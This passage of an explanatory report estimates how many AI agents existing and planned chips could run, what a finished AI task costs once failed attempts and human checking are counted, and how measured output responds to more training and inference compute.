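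19 trillion ÷ (800,000 to 8 million) = 2.4 to 24 million workers

Combining both conversions, Epoch estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate gives little more than a sense of scale. It also applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch stressed that people succeeded at many other tasks that the model failed, however much inference compute it had.

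Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than that. Even if each could fully replace a person, they would have been too few to transform the economy, though they could have transformed a small profession. Epoch put the combined staff of the leading AI developers at around 10,000, so 7 million digital AI researchers would have outnumbered them 700 to one.

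### Counting brains instead of tokens

Some forecasters skip the tokens and divide the available compute by the computing power of a brain. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, OpenAI's inference chips come out much less impressive:

10²⁵ FLOP a day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds) = about 116,000 brains

Epoch describes the 116,000 figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only about 60. That figure also assumes that each brain works around the clock, while Epoch's digital workers work eight hours a day. At eight hours a day, it would be about 347,000 brains, a twentieth of Epoch's estimate. The compute needed to match a brain is so uncertain that the two methods don't clearly conflict. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives anywhere from about 12 million round-the-clock brains to 1,200.

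The token method gives a higher count because GPT-5 can do a task with less computation than a brain would use. On Epoch's figures, GPT-5 needs between 10¹⁶ FLOP (100,000 tokens at 100 billion FLOP each) and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (a million tokens at 600 billion) to do the equivalent of an hour of software work. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, which is 6 to 360 times as much.

The token method is more useful for the economic argument because employers pay for finished work, however much computation it takes. However, it doesn't apply to work the model can't do. The brain method covers every kind of work, but it assumes software that nobody has written.

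### All the world's newest chips

OpenAI's inference chips were a small part of the world total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a much larger group of chips could produce. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot.

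These chips work in racks of 72. A rack has to read each user's text, which mostly takes calculation, and write a reply, which mostly takes moving data out of memory. Operators do both at once, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Suppose a rack of GB200s serves B sessions together, and each session reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In theory, the round takes the longer of these two times:

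Calculation: 1.5 × B milliseconds

Moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the model's parameters a thousand times, once for each token written. More sessions can share those readings, which raises output until there are about 870 sessions and calculation becomes the limit. After that, an extra session only slows the others down. If each session has 25,000 tokens to read instead of 8,000, a rack reaches its limit at about 130 sessions.

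Epoch compared its theoretical model with 111 test runs of a closely related version of Kimi and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. After correcting for this, it estimated that the 3.4 million chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens, and 500 million with 128,000.

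The two longer lengths are typical of agents, which have to keep track of files, instructions and the results of earlier steps. Dividing a day's output by METR's 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day gives 65 to 650 million digital workers at 25,000 tokens of input, and 5 to 54 million at 128,000. The number therefore falls by a factor of about twelve when agents need five times as much input. The conversion is crude because it applies GPT-5's token counts to a different model, which may need more attempts or fail altogether, and assumes every chip serves agents day and night. But it suggests that the chips in existence by the end of 2025 could have supplied at least millions of digital workers for suitable tasks, and possibly hundreds of millions.

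### Hundreds of millions of agents by 2027

In October 2026, Li and Bye estimated how many AI agents could run at the end of 2027. They started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its makers can't produce enough of it. They used projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300s, or other chips of equal capacity, the industry could build, then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run.

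By one estimate, agents using the most capable current models could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, so the hardware would run roughly 33 to 170 million agents at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, it would run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the figure of nearly 2 billion as an upper bound. For comparison, the US has about 100 million knowledge workers.

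The choice of model affects the estimate more than any uncertainty about the hardware. In the AgentPerf tests, each GB300 served 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used that figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. Each GB300 would serve only one to five agents running a frontier model.

These totals assume that all the hardware runs agents, but developers will keep a large part of it for research and training. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they assumed that only 20% of the compute would serve paying customers, which would leave 7 to 34 million frontier agents. Delays in building data centres could also keep some chips idle past 2027.

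The factor of 4.2 leaves out speed, and agents can be much faster or slower than people. An agent that writes 20 tokens a second, the slowest speed in the AgentPerf tests, produces about 12 million tokens in a week of nonstop running. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, so a 40-hour week takes 4 to 40 million. The agent would therefore do the work of 0.3 to 3 full-time people, which makes 4.2 too high. At 60 tokens a second, it would do the work of about 1 to 9. Running nonstop also requires a supply of tasks overnight, and an agent that needs someone's approval sits idle until that person gets to work.

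Hours are an even worse measure of quality. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard it expects of an employee. If a model's reports aren't good enough to use, it counts as zero digital workers for that task however many copies are running, because the extra copies may produce reports with the same faults.

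### How an older forecast has held up

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI overtaking human researchers by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) estimated the hardware behind it in *Compute Forecast*. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year. Together these would multiply the world's stock of AI computing power by about 2.25 each year, bringing it to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

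AI investment and computing capacity have so far grown slightly faster than Dean forecast. He predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch later counted 20 million. He predicted 40 million for the end of 2026, and sales are on course for more than 50 million. He expected companies to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. By May 2026, Epoch expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion within the year. Dean also thought the leading developer would use around 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

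Dean made a bolder forecast of digital workers. He expected the leading developer to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking at any moment as 50 million people. This would require roughly 600 tokens a second from each H100-equivalent, not far above the 460 or so implied by Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. But the forecast depends heavily on a superintelligent model needing little more compute per token than GPT-5 did. Dean relied on rapid improvements in algorithms and on chips designed for inference. If frontier models instead run at one to five agents per chip, as Li and Bye's figures imply, a million fast copies would need far more than 6% of a developer's compute.

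### What limits the supply

A finished accelerator needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Dean expected HBM and packaging to hold back production through 2027. Each had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024, but only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make HBM, and TSMC does most of the packaging. Both processes also get harder with each generation of chips. HBM makers, for instance, are moving from stacks of eight memory chips to twelve and sixteen.

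Silicon was in better supply. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so chip makers could expand production by taking over capacity that had been used for phones and computers. Dean thought this could not last much beyond 2027. After that, he expected silicon supply to slow the growth of chip production from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25.

Agents need especially large amounts of memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, notes that the stored records of long sessions fill the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and force operators to move some of them to slower memory. Adding processors would not solve this without adding memory too.

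Power is another constraint. The chips that Epoch had counted by January 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. At the 16 watts per agent that Nvidia reported, the 33 million GB300s implied by Li and Bye's estimate would need about 31 gigawatts for the chips and about 62 gigawatts in total. Dean used a different method and also arrived at 62 gigawatts for the end of 2027. He expected US demand to be 50 gigawatts, or about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. That share is manageable nationally, but the power has to reach particular sites on time.

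Money may run short sooner. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 2.2 times a year, near the low end of Epoch's expected range of two to three. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records a June 2026 projection by Epoch that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings to keep building at the same pace.

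OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow their compute faster than the world's total by taking a larger share of it. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy. The supply of digital workers therefore can't be taken as given in an argument about economic growth, because after a few years it depends on how much growth earlier digital workers have produced.

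### Is demand outgrowing supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4 times a year, for a fixed model and length of text. Demand seemed to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processed had risen about tenfold in a year, and so had an estimate for all providers combined.

Epoch gauged demand by looking at the heaviest users. Some Apple software engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it as heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips in Epoch's calculation could supply between 500 million and 20 billion, which would be enough for short requests but possibly not for agents working with long texts.

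Token counts exaggerate demand for computation, however. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. An operator who has stored the results of processing that text doesn't need to process it again, though storing them takes up scarce memory. Users can also switch to smaller models when prices rise, and Epoch doesn't know the average size of the models behind the current totals.

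OpenAI's own researchers are a more extreme example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that their use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers would pay, has doubled roughly every month. But researchers at an AI company don't pay those prices themselves, and they are unusually well placed to find work for agents, so few other workplaces are likely to match them.

Rental prices are better evidence because they reflect what buyers pay, and they show that buyers were short of compute, at least in the spring of 2026. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of that year, even though the supply of chips was growing quickly. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of one SpaceXAI data centre and part of another, almost as much as OpenAI had spent on cloud computing in 2025.

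The fleet planned for the end of 2027 will be several times larger. To use it fully at current prices, AI companies would need much more revenue than even their rapid growth would bring, and Li and Bye think there could be a glut of agents. People would then find more uses for the cheaper agents, but each agent would earn less, as happened with arithmetic once computers made it plentiful.

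## What does an hour's worth of work cost when AI does it?

A glut would make agents cheaper to hire, but employers want finished work. The cost of getting that work from AI limits what anyone will pay a person to do the same job. A model's price list gives only part of this cost, because some attempts fail and someone usually has to check the results.

### The cost of a finished task

cost of a finished task = (tokens used × price per token) ÷ chance of success + cost of checking

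Dividing by the chance of success accounts for failed attempts. If a model succeeds half the time, the employer pays for two attempts on average to get one that works. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

Checking the AI's work costs almost nothing when software can do it, for instance by running a program's tests. When a person does the checking, the employer pays for their time on every attempt, including the failed ones.

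In 2025 Epoch AI worked out a simple case from the same token counts it used to estimate the number of digital workers. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens for the same work cost $1 to $10, at $10 per million. This covers a single attempt and no checking. Suppose that half the attempts succeed, and that an engineer on $75 an hour spends ten minutes checking each one:

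Tokens: ($1 to $10) ÷ 0.5 = $2 to $20

Checking: $12.50 ÷ 0.5 = $25

Total: $27 to $45

Using the model still costs less than the engineer's $75, but more than half of the total now pays for the engineer to check the work. Even if tokens were free, the total would still be $25.

### The same calculation for a late-2026 agent

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the previous version, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Input prices matter a great deal for agents because they reread so much. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis reports that running the model on its Intelligence Index, a collection of nine benchmarks, took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. That is about 103 input tokens for each output token.

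When stored results spare the model from processing a text again, Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). For the whole Intelligence Index, the difference is large:

Output: 275 million tokens × $40 per million = $11,000

Input at full price: 28.3 billion tokens × $8 per million = $226,400

Input at the reuse price: 28.3 billion tokens × $0.20 per million = $5,660

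The actual input cost lies between the last two figures, since the model has to process each text once before it can reuse anything.

The discount on reused input has also grown. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page lists the June 2026 model, Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with 90% off reused input. An agent that rereads 100 tokens for each one it writes would have cost about $150 per million output tokens in June and about $60 in November. That 60% drop is three times as large as the drop in headline prices.

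The average Intelligence Index task cost $26.54 and took the model 44 minutes. To compare this with a person, we can assume that the average task would take an engineer an hour, and use a different model's score on a different test as the chance of success. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using desktop software, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

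| | GPT-5, 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | $1 to $10 | $26.54 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 73% |
| Tokens per finished task | $2 to $20 | $37 |
| Checking, at $12.50 per attempt | $25 | $17 |
| Total | $27 to $45 | $54 |
| Engineer's pay for the hour | $75 | $75 |

On these assumptions, the agent saves $21. The engineer would be cheaper if they could do the task in less than about 43 minutes. Anthropic's fast mode charges double for up to 2.5 times the speed. An attempt in that mode would cost about $53 and might take 18 minutes.

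The two columns don't describe the same work. The second uses the most capable model on the Intelligence Index, on a setting that makes it write a lot, and many jobs need neither that model nor that setting. The median price among comparable models is $10 per million output tokens, and the median amount of output on the index is 72.8 million tokens. A model at both medians would write its answers for $728 instead of $11,000, but the median score is 40, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. Finding out whether AI has become cheaper requires comparing prices for work of the same quality.

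### The price of a fixed score

In a study published in September 2026, Epoch AI measured how the price of reaching a given benchmark score changed over the past three years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. The study used five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates, searching across models, reasoning settings and token limits. The price could therefore fall because tokens became cheaper or because a newer model needed fewer of them.

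The cost of achieving a given score fell by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost is left after a year (0.53⁴), roughly a thirteenfold fall. Costs fell faster in mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, than in games, where the factor was 7 to 10. Coarser data suggest that prices have fallen at a similar rate since late 2021.

The study's best-known example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question. This 725-fold fall equals more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. It fits the study's finding that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They drop by 66% per quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% per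 quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

These are the prices customers pay, and AI companies have been losing money. Nils Lehr, commenting on the summary, pointed out that prices may have fallen partly because investors subsidise users. Subsidies could explain some of the fall, but hardly a factor of 725. A more serious limitation for the economic argument is that exam questions have known answers, so the AI's work needs no checking. When work does need checking, that cost can stay the same even if the cost of tokens falls thirteenfold.

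### The price of a token

Government statisticians usually track software prices by following each product's price over time. This works badly for AI because companies seldom change a model's price much after release. Most improvement comes from new models, which cost about as much as the weaker ones they replace.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to correct for this. Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one measure of capability. A regression then separated the effect of a model's capability on its price from the effect of the month:

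log(price per token) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changed. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 0.51 a year on a log scale. Individual models' own prices fell by only 7% a year. The average listed price rose by 0.07 a year in logs, but improvements in the models on sale were worth 0.58 a year, so the price adjusted for capability fell by 0.51.

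Zhu's first version, from August, gave a faster fall of 0.73 a year. It included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live websites instead of archived ones. The change of source had made prices seem to fall, so Zhu dropped that month.

The corrected estimate is also fragile. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Six of the benchmarks may have leaked into some models' training data. Leaving them out hardly changes the models' ranking, but it changes the gaps between them and lowers the estimated fall to between 0.34 and 0.38 a year. Other ways of handling errors in the capability measure raise it to as much as 0.89.

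### How both findings can hold

Epoch's thirteenfold fall is 92% a year, far more than the 40% in Zhu's index. Part of the gap may arise because the studies cover different periods and Epoch follows only the cheapest way to reach each score. But when Zhu followed the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, their prices per token fell by only 37% a year, or 57% for a higher level. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Zhu's index follows the price of a token, while Epoch's follows the price of an answer, which also falls when a newer model reaches the same score with fewer tokens.

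A customer who always buys the newest model may see neither saving. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, may produce orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same benchmark. If the price per token falls by 40% but the number of tokens per task doubles, the task costs 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times as much as before. The customer may get better work for the money, and someone content with last year's quality could still pay far less.

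Zhu has withdrawn a result from the August version of *The Price of Intelligence*, which reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use had grown faster than token prices fell. The result relied on token counts that Artificial Analysis measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and that Zhu applied to every earlier month. Depending on the method, the log price per task rises by 0.79 a year, rises by 0.31 or falls by 0.48, and none of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found to be the cheapest for at least one score, so they can't be used to test Epoch's result.

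Models with cheaper tokens can also cost more per correct answer. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) compared small, medium and large models on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The small model used 4.25 times as many tokens as a single request would suggest and completed only 21.4% of the tasks correctly, so it used about 20 times the expected tokens for each correct answer (4.25 ÷ 0.214). On simple arithmetic problems, all three sizes used only 1.3 to 1.4 times the expected number, so a small model's lower price could save money there.

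### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

A person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but an AI agent's cost may rise faster. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined a METR chart showing the longest tasks each agent could complete with a 50% success rate for a given amount of money. The chart measures a task's length by the time a person would need. Dividing the money by that length gives an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's, which the chart puts at about $120.

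At its most economical task length, each agent was much cheaper than the engineer, with rates from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs rose sharply near the limit of what the agents could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total rose from about $10 to $240, or about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On 90-minute tasks, the longest it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

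Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, but warns that the chart covers few models. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older, more expensive model, so the true figures could be several times lower. The chart's figures also seem too high because they show the most an agent is allowed to spend on any one task. That limit must cover the agent's most expensive successes, some of them on tasks much longer than two hours, so a typical two-hour task would cost less. Epoch's figure of $1 to $10 for an hour-long task, also based on METR's tests of GPT-5, likewise suggests that the chart's costs are too high.

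Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. Once a model can do something, developers can train smaller ones to do it more cheaply. If the cost of long tasks fell as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score does on average, a rate of $120 an hour would drop to about $9 within a year. Nobody has shown that it falls that fast, but if it did, high costs would only delay the use of agents for each new length of task by a year or so.

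A July note, METR (2026), describes how people's and agents' scores on a task rise with spending, and generally draws the agents' curves as flattening sooner. METR's expenditure horizon is the point at which agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the paper leaves out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 gets similar results with 26% fewer steps on average, which should move the horizon towards longer tasks.

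Reliability may matter more than the price of tokens. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation from early 2026, uses Ord's idea that an agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Each further half-life of work halves the chance of success again, so the cost of a success grows exponentially, while a person's cost grows in proportion to the length. Suppose the half-life is two hours, an attempt costs $5 for each hour of the task's length, and an engineer costs $75 an hour. For a task of t hours:

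agent's cost = $5 × t × 2^(t/2)

engineer's cost = $75 × t

The AI and the engineer cost the same when 2^(t/2) is 15, which is at about 7.8 hours. For longer tasks the engineer is cheaper. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the break-even point would rise to 14.5 hours. That is a considerable gain, although the calculation's author argues that cheaper inference cannot shift the break-even point meaningfully.

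The author's conclusion looks stronger once the cost of checking is included. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking each hour's worth of work, every attempt costs another $12.50 per hour of task length, and the limit drops to 4.2 hours. Free tokens would raise it only to 5.2 hours, while doubling the half-life would raise it to 8.4. However, the model understates what agents can do because it assumes that every failure means starting from scratch. An agent that notices its own mistakes can do better, and so can an employer who divides a long job into short pieces and checks each one.

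### Where people are still cheaper

If no model does a task well enough, the cost per finished task is infinite, whatever the price of tokens. This can be true even when a model gets most of a job right. The best models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's own work tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

People are also cheaper when a task needs one of the best models but isn't worth much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. An average Intelligence Index task costs $26.54, which would pay a $75-an-hour engineer for only 21 minutes but someone on $5 an hour for more than five hours. The cheapest human labour may therefore stay competitive longest in work that looks too poorly paid to automate, until a cheaper model can do it.

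Even if tokens were free, AI would save little or no money on work that takes nearly as long to check as to do. It saves money only if the time needed to check an attempt, divided by the time needed to do the work, is less than the model's chance of success. If that chance is 50%, checking a one-hour task must take less than 30 minutes. A programmer can often test a repair in a few minutes, but a lawyer looking for a clause the model may have missed might have to read the whole contract.

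The formula also leaves out the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. Suppose an agent saves $50 per task but is one percentage point more likely than a person to make an error that costs $10,000. On average, the extra errors cost $100 per task, so the employer loses $50 per task by using the agent.

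## How much does measured output rise when more compute is used?

Cheap AI work makes output grow in proportion to compute only if each extra chip keeps adding to the work done. Two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, come closest to testing this directly. Merali paid professionals to do realistic tasks with language models trained with different amounts of compute, then measured how quickly and how well the professionals worked.

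### What a tenfold increase in training compute buys

The 2024 version of Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* describes an experiment with 300 professional translators, who translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided, as a measure of skill, and then five more. Merali randomly assigned them to one of thirteen models or to a control group that worked without AI. Three experienced translators graded each text out of seven. Participants earned $10 for the whole set and another $2 for each text with a grade of at least six, so they had reason to be quick and careful.

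For the 2025 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again gave each participant either one of thirteen models or none. About 90% of applicants failed the screening. Those who passed did tasks such as evaluating suppliers' contracts, revising a financial report or making slides. They earned $15 per task, and double that if an expert in their field rated the result at least five out of seven.

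| | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task without AI | 10 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Gain from having any model at all | 31% less time | 81% more base pay per minute |
| Time saved per tenfold increase in training compute | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| p-value of that saving | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| Change in grade per tenfold increase | 0.25 points higher | none (analytical tasks only) |

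The 2025 result has a p-value of 0.31, which means that if compute made no difference, an effect at least this large would still appear by luck 31% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with compute having had no effect on speed. Merali has better evidence that newer models help, whatever the reason. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, with a p-value of about 0.04.

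A translator who needs 12.3% less time produces 14% more per hour (1 ÷ 0.877). For the consultants, analysts and managers, the gain is about 7%. Both are far below the 58% that even Shulman's historical elasticity of one-fifth would give for ten times the compute. At a gain of 14% for each tenfold increase in training compute, doubling the translators' speed would take about 200,000 times as much.

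A small gain can still justify a large training run, because a company trains a model once and any number of people can then use it. Suppose a million professionals earn $100,000 a year each and use AI for all their work. A better model that saves 6.3% of their time would save $6.3 billion worth of time a year. If it cost $1 billion to train instead of $100 million, the savings would cover the extra $900 million in less than two months.

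The time saved also varied widely between translators. A tenfold increase in training compute saved 21.1% of the time for those who had been slower than the median on the text they translated unaided, but only 4.9% for the faster ones. So better models mostly narrowed the gap between translators, and a workforce that is already skilled has less to gain from them.

### How much of the gain comes from compute?

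Newer models differ from older ones in more than the compute that went into them. They also have better designs, better data and better training methods. To separate these, Merali started from the yearly gain and subtracted the part that compute could explain. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, and the experiment gave a saving of about 6% per tenfold increase:

Total saving per year: 8.3%

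Due to compute: log₁₀(6.2) × 6.08% = 4.8%

Due to everything else: 8.3% − 4.8% = 3.5%

Merali's headline figures are 56% for compute and 44% for better algorithms, though the rounded numbers above give 58% and 42%. The difference doesn't matter, because the estimate for compute is so imprecise that the true split could be very different. The 44% is also a residual, so it includes everything other than compute that improved over time, such as users' growing skill with the tools.

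If the split between chips and algorithms is roughly right, a forecast based on chips alone would miss almost half of the improvement in people's speed. That half also depends on compute, since developers use compute to find better algorithms.

### The people in the experiment held the models back

Merali also had experts grade the models' unaided work on analytical tasks that needed no outside tools. The average grade rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above six out of seven. People without AI averaged 3.52, while those with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used.

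People improved a weak model's drafts but made the work of one of the strongest models worse. Those using the strong model could have earned the bonus more often by submitting its answer unedited. This counts against the idea that people will stay competitive by working alongside AI, at least on short tasks that a chatbot can do by itself. It also means that experiments with assisted workers probably understate how much compute raises output when a company lets the model finish the job.

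A year of AI progress saved 10.7% of the time on analytical tasks but only 4.8% on tasks that needed several steps with outside software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 4.8% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants had to use a plain chat window, so the model could only advise them while they operated the software. Current agents operate the software themselves, but the experiment didn't measure how much time that saves.

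All of Merali's tasks were short, and all the participants already had work to do. The experiments therefore measure how much a better model adds to a fixed amount of human work, not what happens when a company runs more copies of the model.

### More attempts at the same task

A company can also use more inference compute on each task by letting the model reason longer or try again. OpenAI reported results for repeated attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without seeing its source code. Four attempts take about four times the compute of one.

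| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts | Expected within four if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |

The last column shows what would happen if each attempt were independent of the others. The older model, Sol, fell far short of those figures. After four attempts it had still failed on almost a third of the tasks, many of which were probably beyond its ability. Astra solved more tasks in one attempt than Sol did in four, so a company with access to Astra would waste money buying extra attempts from Sol.

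For Sol, quadrupling the compute added 12.8 percentage points. Researchers often find that success rises roughly in a straight line when they plot it against the logarithm of compute:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

On such a line, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If Sol's results followed one, b would be about 21 points, and Sol would solve about 77% of the tasks in ten attempts and 98% in a hundred. Two measurements cannot establish a straight line, and the tasks still unsolved after four attempts are likely to be the hardest, so the true gains would probably be smaller.

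Better models can also need less compute for the same work. On a test of writing exploits for recently discovered software flaws, OpenAI found that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol while using far fewer output tokens. Comparing only these two models would make it look as if using fewer tokens improves results, so researchers have to vary inference compute within a single model to measure its effect.

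### Logarithmic gains and proportional output

Suppose an agent completes 50 of a company's 100 daily tasks, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to its success rate. With a thousand times the compute, it completes 80. Output rises by 60%, an elasticity of about 0.07.

If the company has 1,000 tasks a day instead of 100, it can use the first tenfold increase in compute to attempt each task once and complete 500. Output then rises tenfold, in proportion to compute, because the company had more work of the same kind and value waiting. The agent is no better than before, and the logarithmic relationship still holds for each task.

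Logarithmic returns on a benchmark show what happens when someone keeps adding compute to a fixed list of tasks. For economic output to rise in proportion to compute, companies have to keep finding new tasks worth about as much as the old ones. A benchmark can't test whether they will, so its logarithmic returns don't refute the claim that output scales with compute.

A few extra percentage points can also be worth far more than they seem. Take a job made up of 20 steps, each as hard for Astra as an average SRE-Bench task, which fails if any step fails:

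One attempt at each step: 0.88²⁰ = 8% of jobs completed

Up to four attempts at each step: 0.992²⁰ = 85% of jobs completed

AI completes eleven times as many jobs with at most four times the compute. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that something, such as a software test, can tell a correct attempt from a wrong one. If a person has to choose among four plausible answers, checking again requires human work, and the person may choose a wrong answer.

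Buyers already pay much more to get the last few tasks in every hundred right. The analyst firm Signal65 calculated that $100 buys 41 correctly completed office tasks from Claude Fable 5.1, 74 from Opus 5, 191 from the open-weight GLM-5.2 on rented hardware, and 1,295 from the small model Qwen3.8-27B. It describes the extra cost of the best model as the price of avoiding the last seven failures in every hundred. That would be a bad bargain for sorting routine support requests but might be a very good one for the 20-step job above.

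Thinking for longer takes time as well as money. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first token in Artificial Analysis's tests. O'Shei considers it suited to work that can run overnight, such as reviewing the documents in a large lawsuit, and recommends using such a model only after a cheaper one has failed. If companies follow that advice, they will use the most compute on the tasks where each token achieves the least, and their average return on compute will look worse than for easy tasks alone.

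### Can AI do the work of Epoch's staff?

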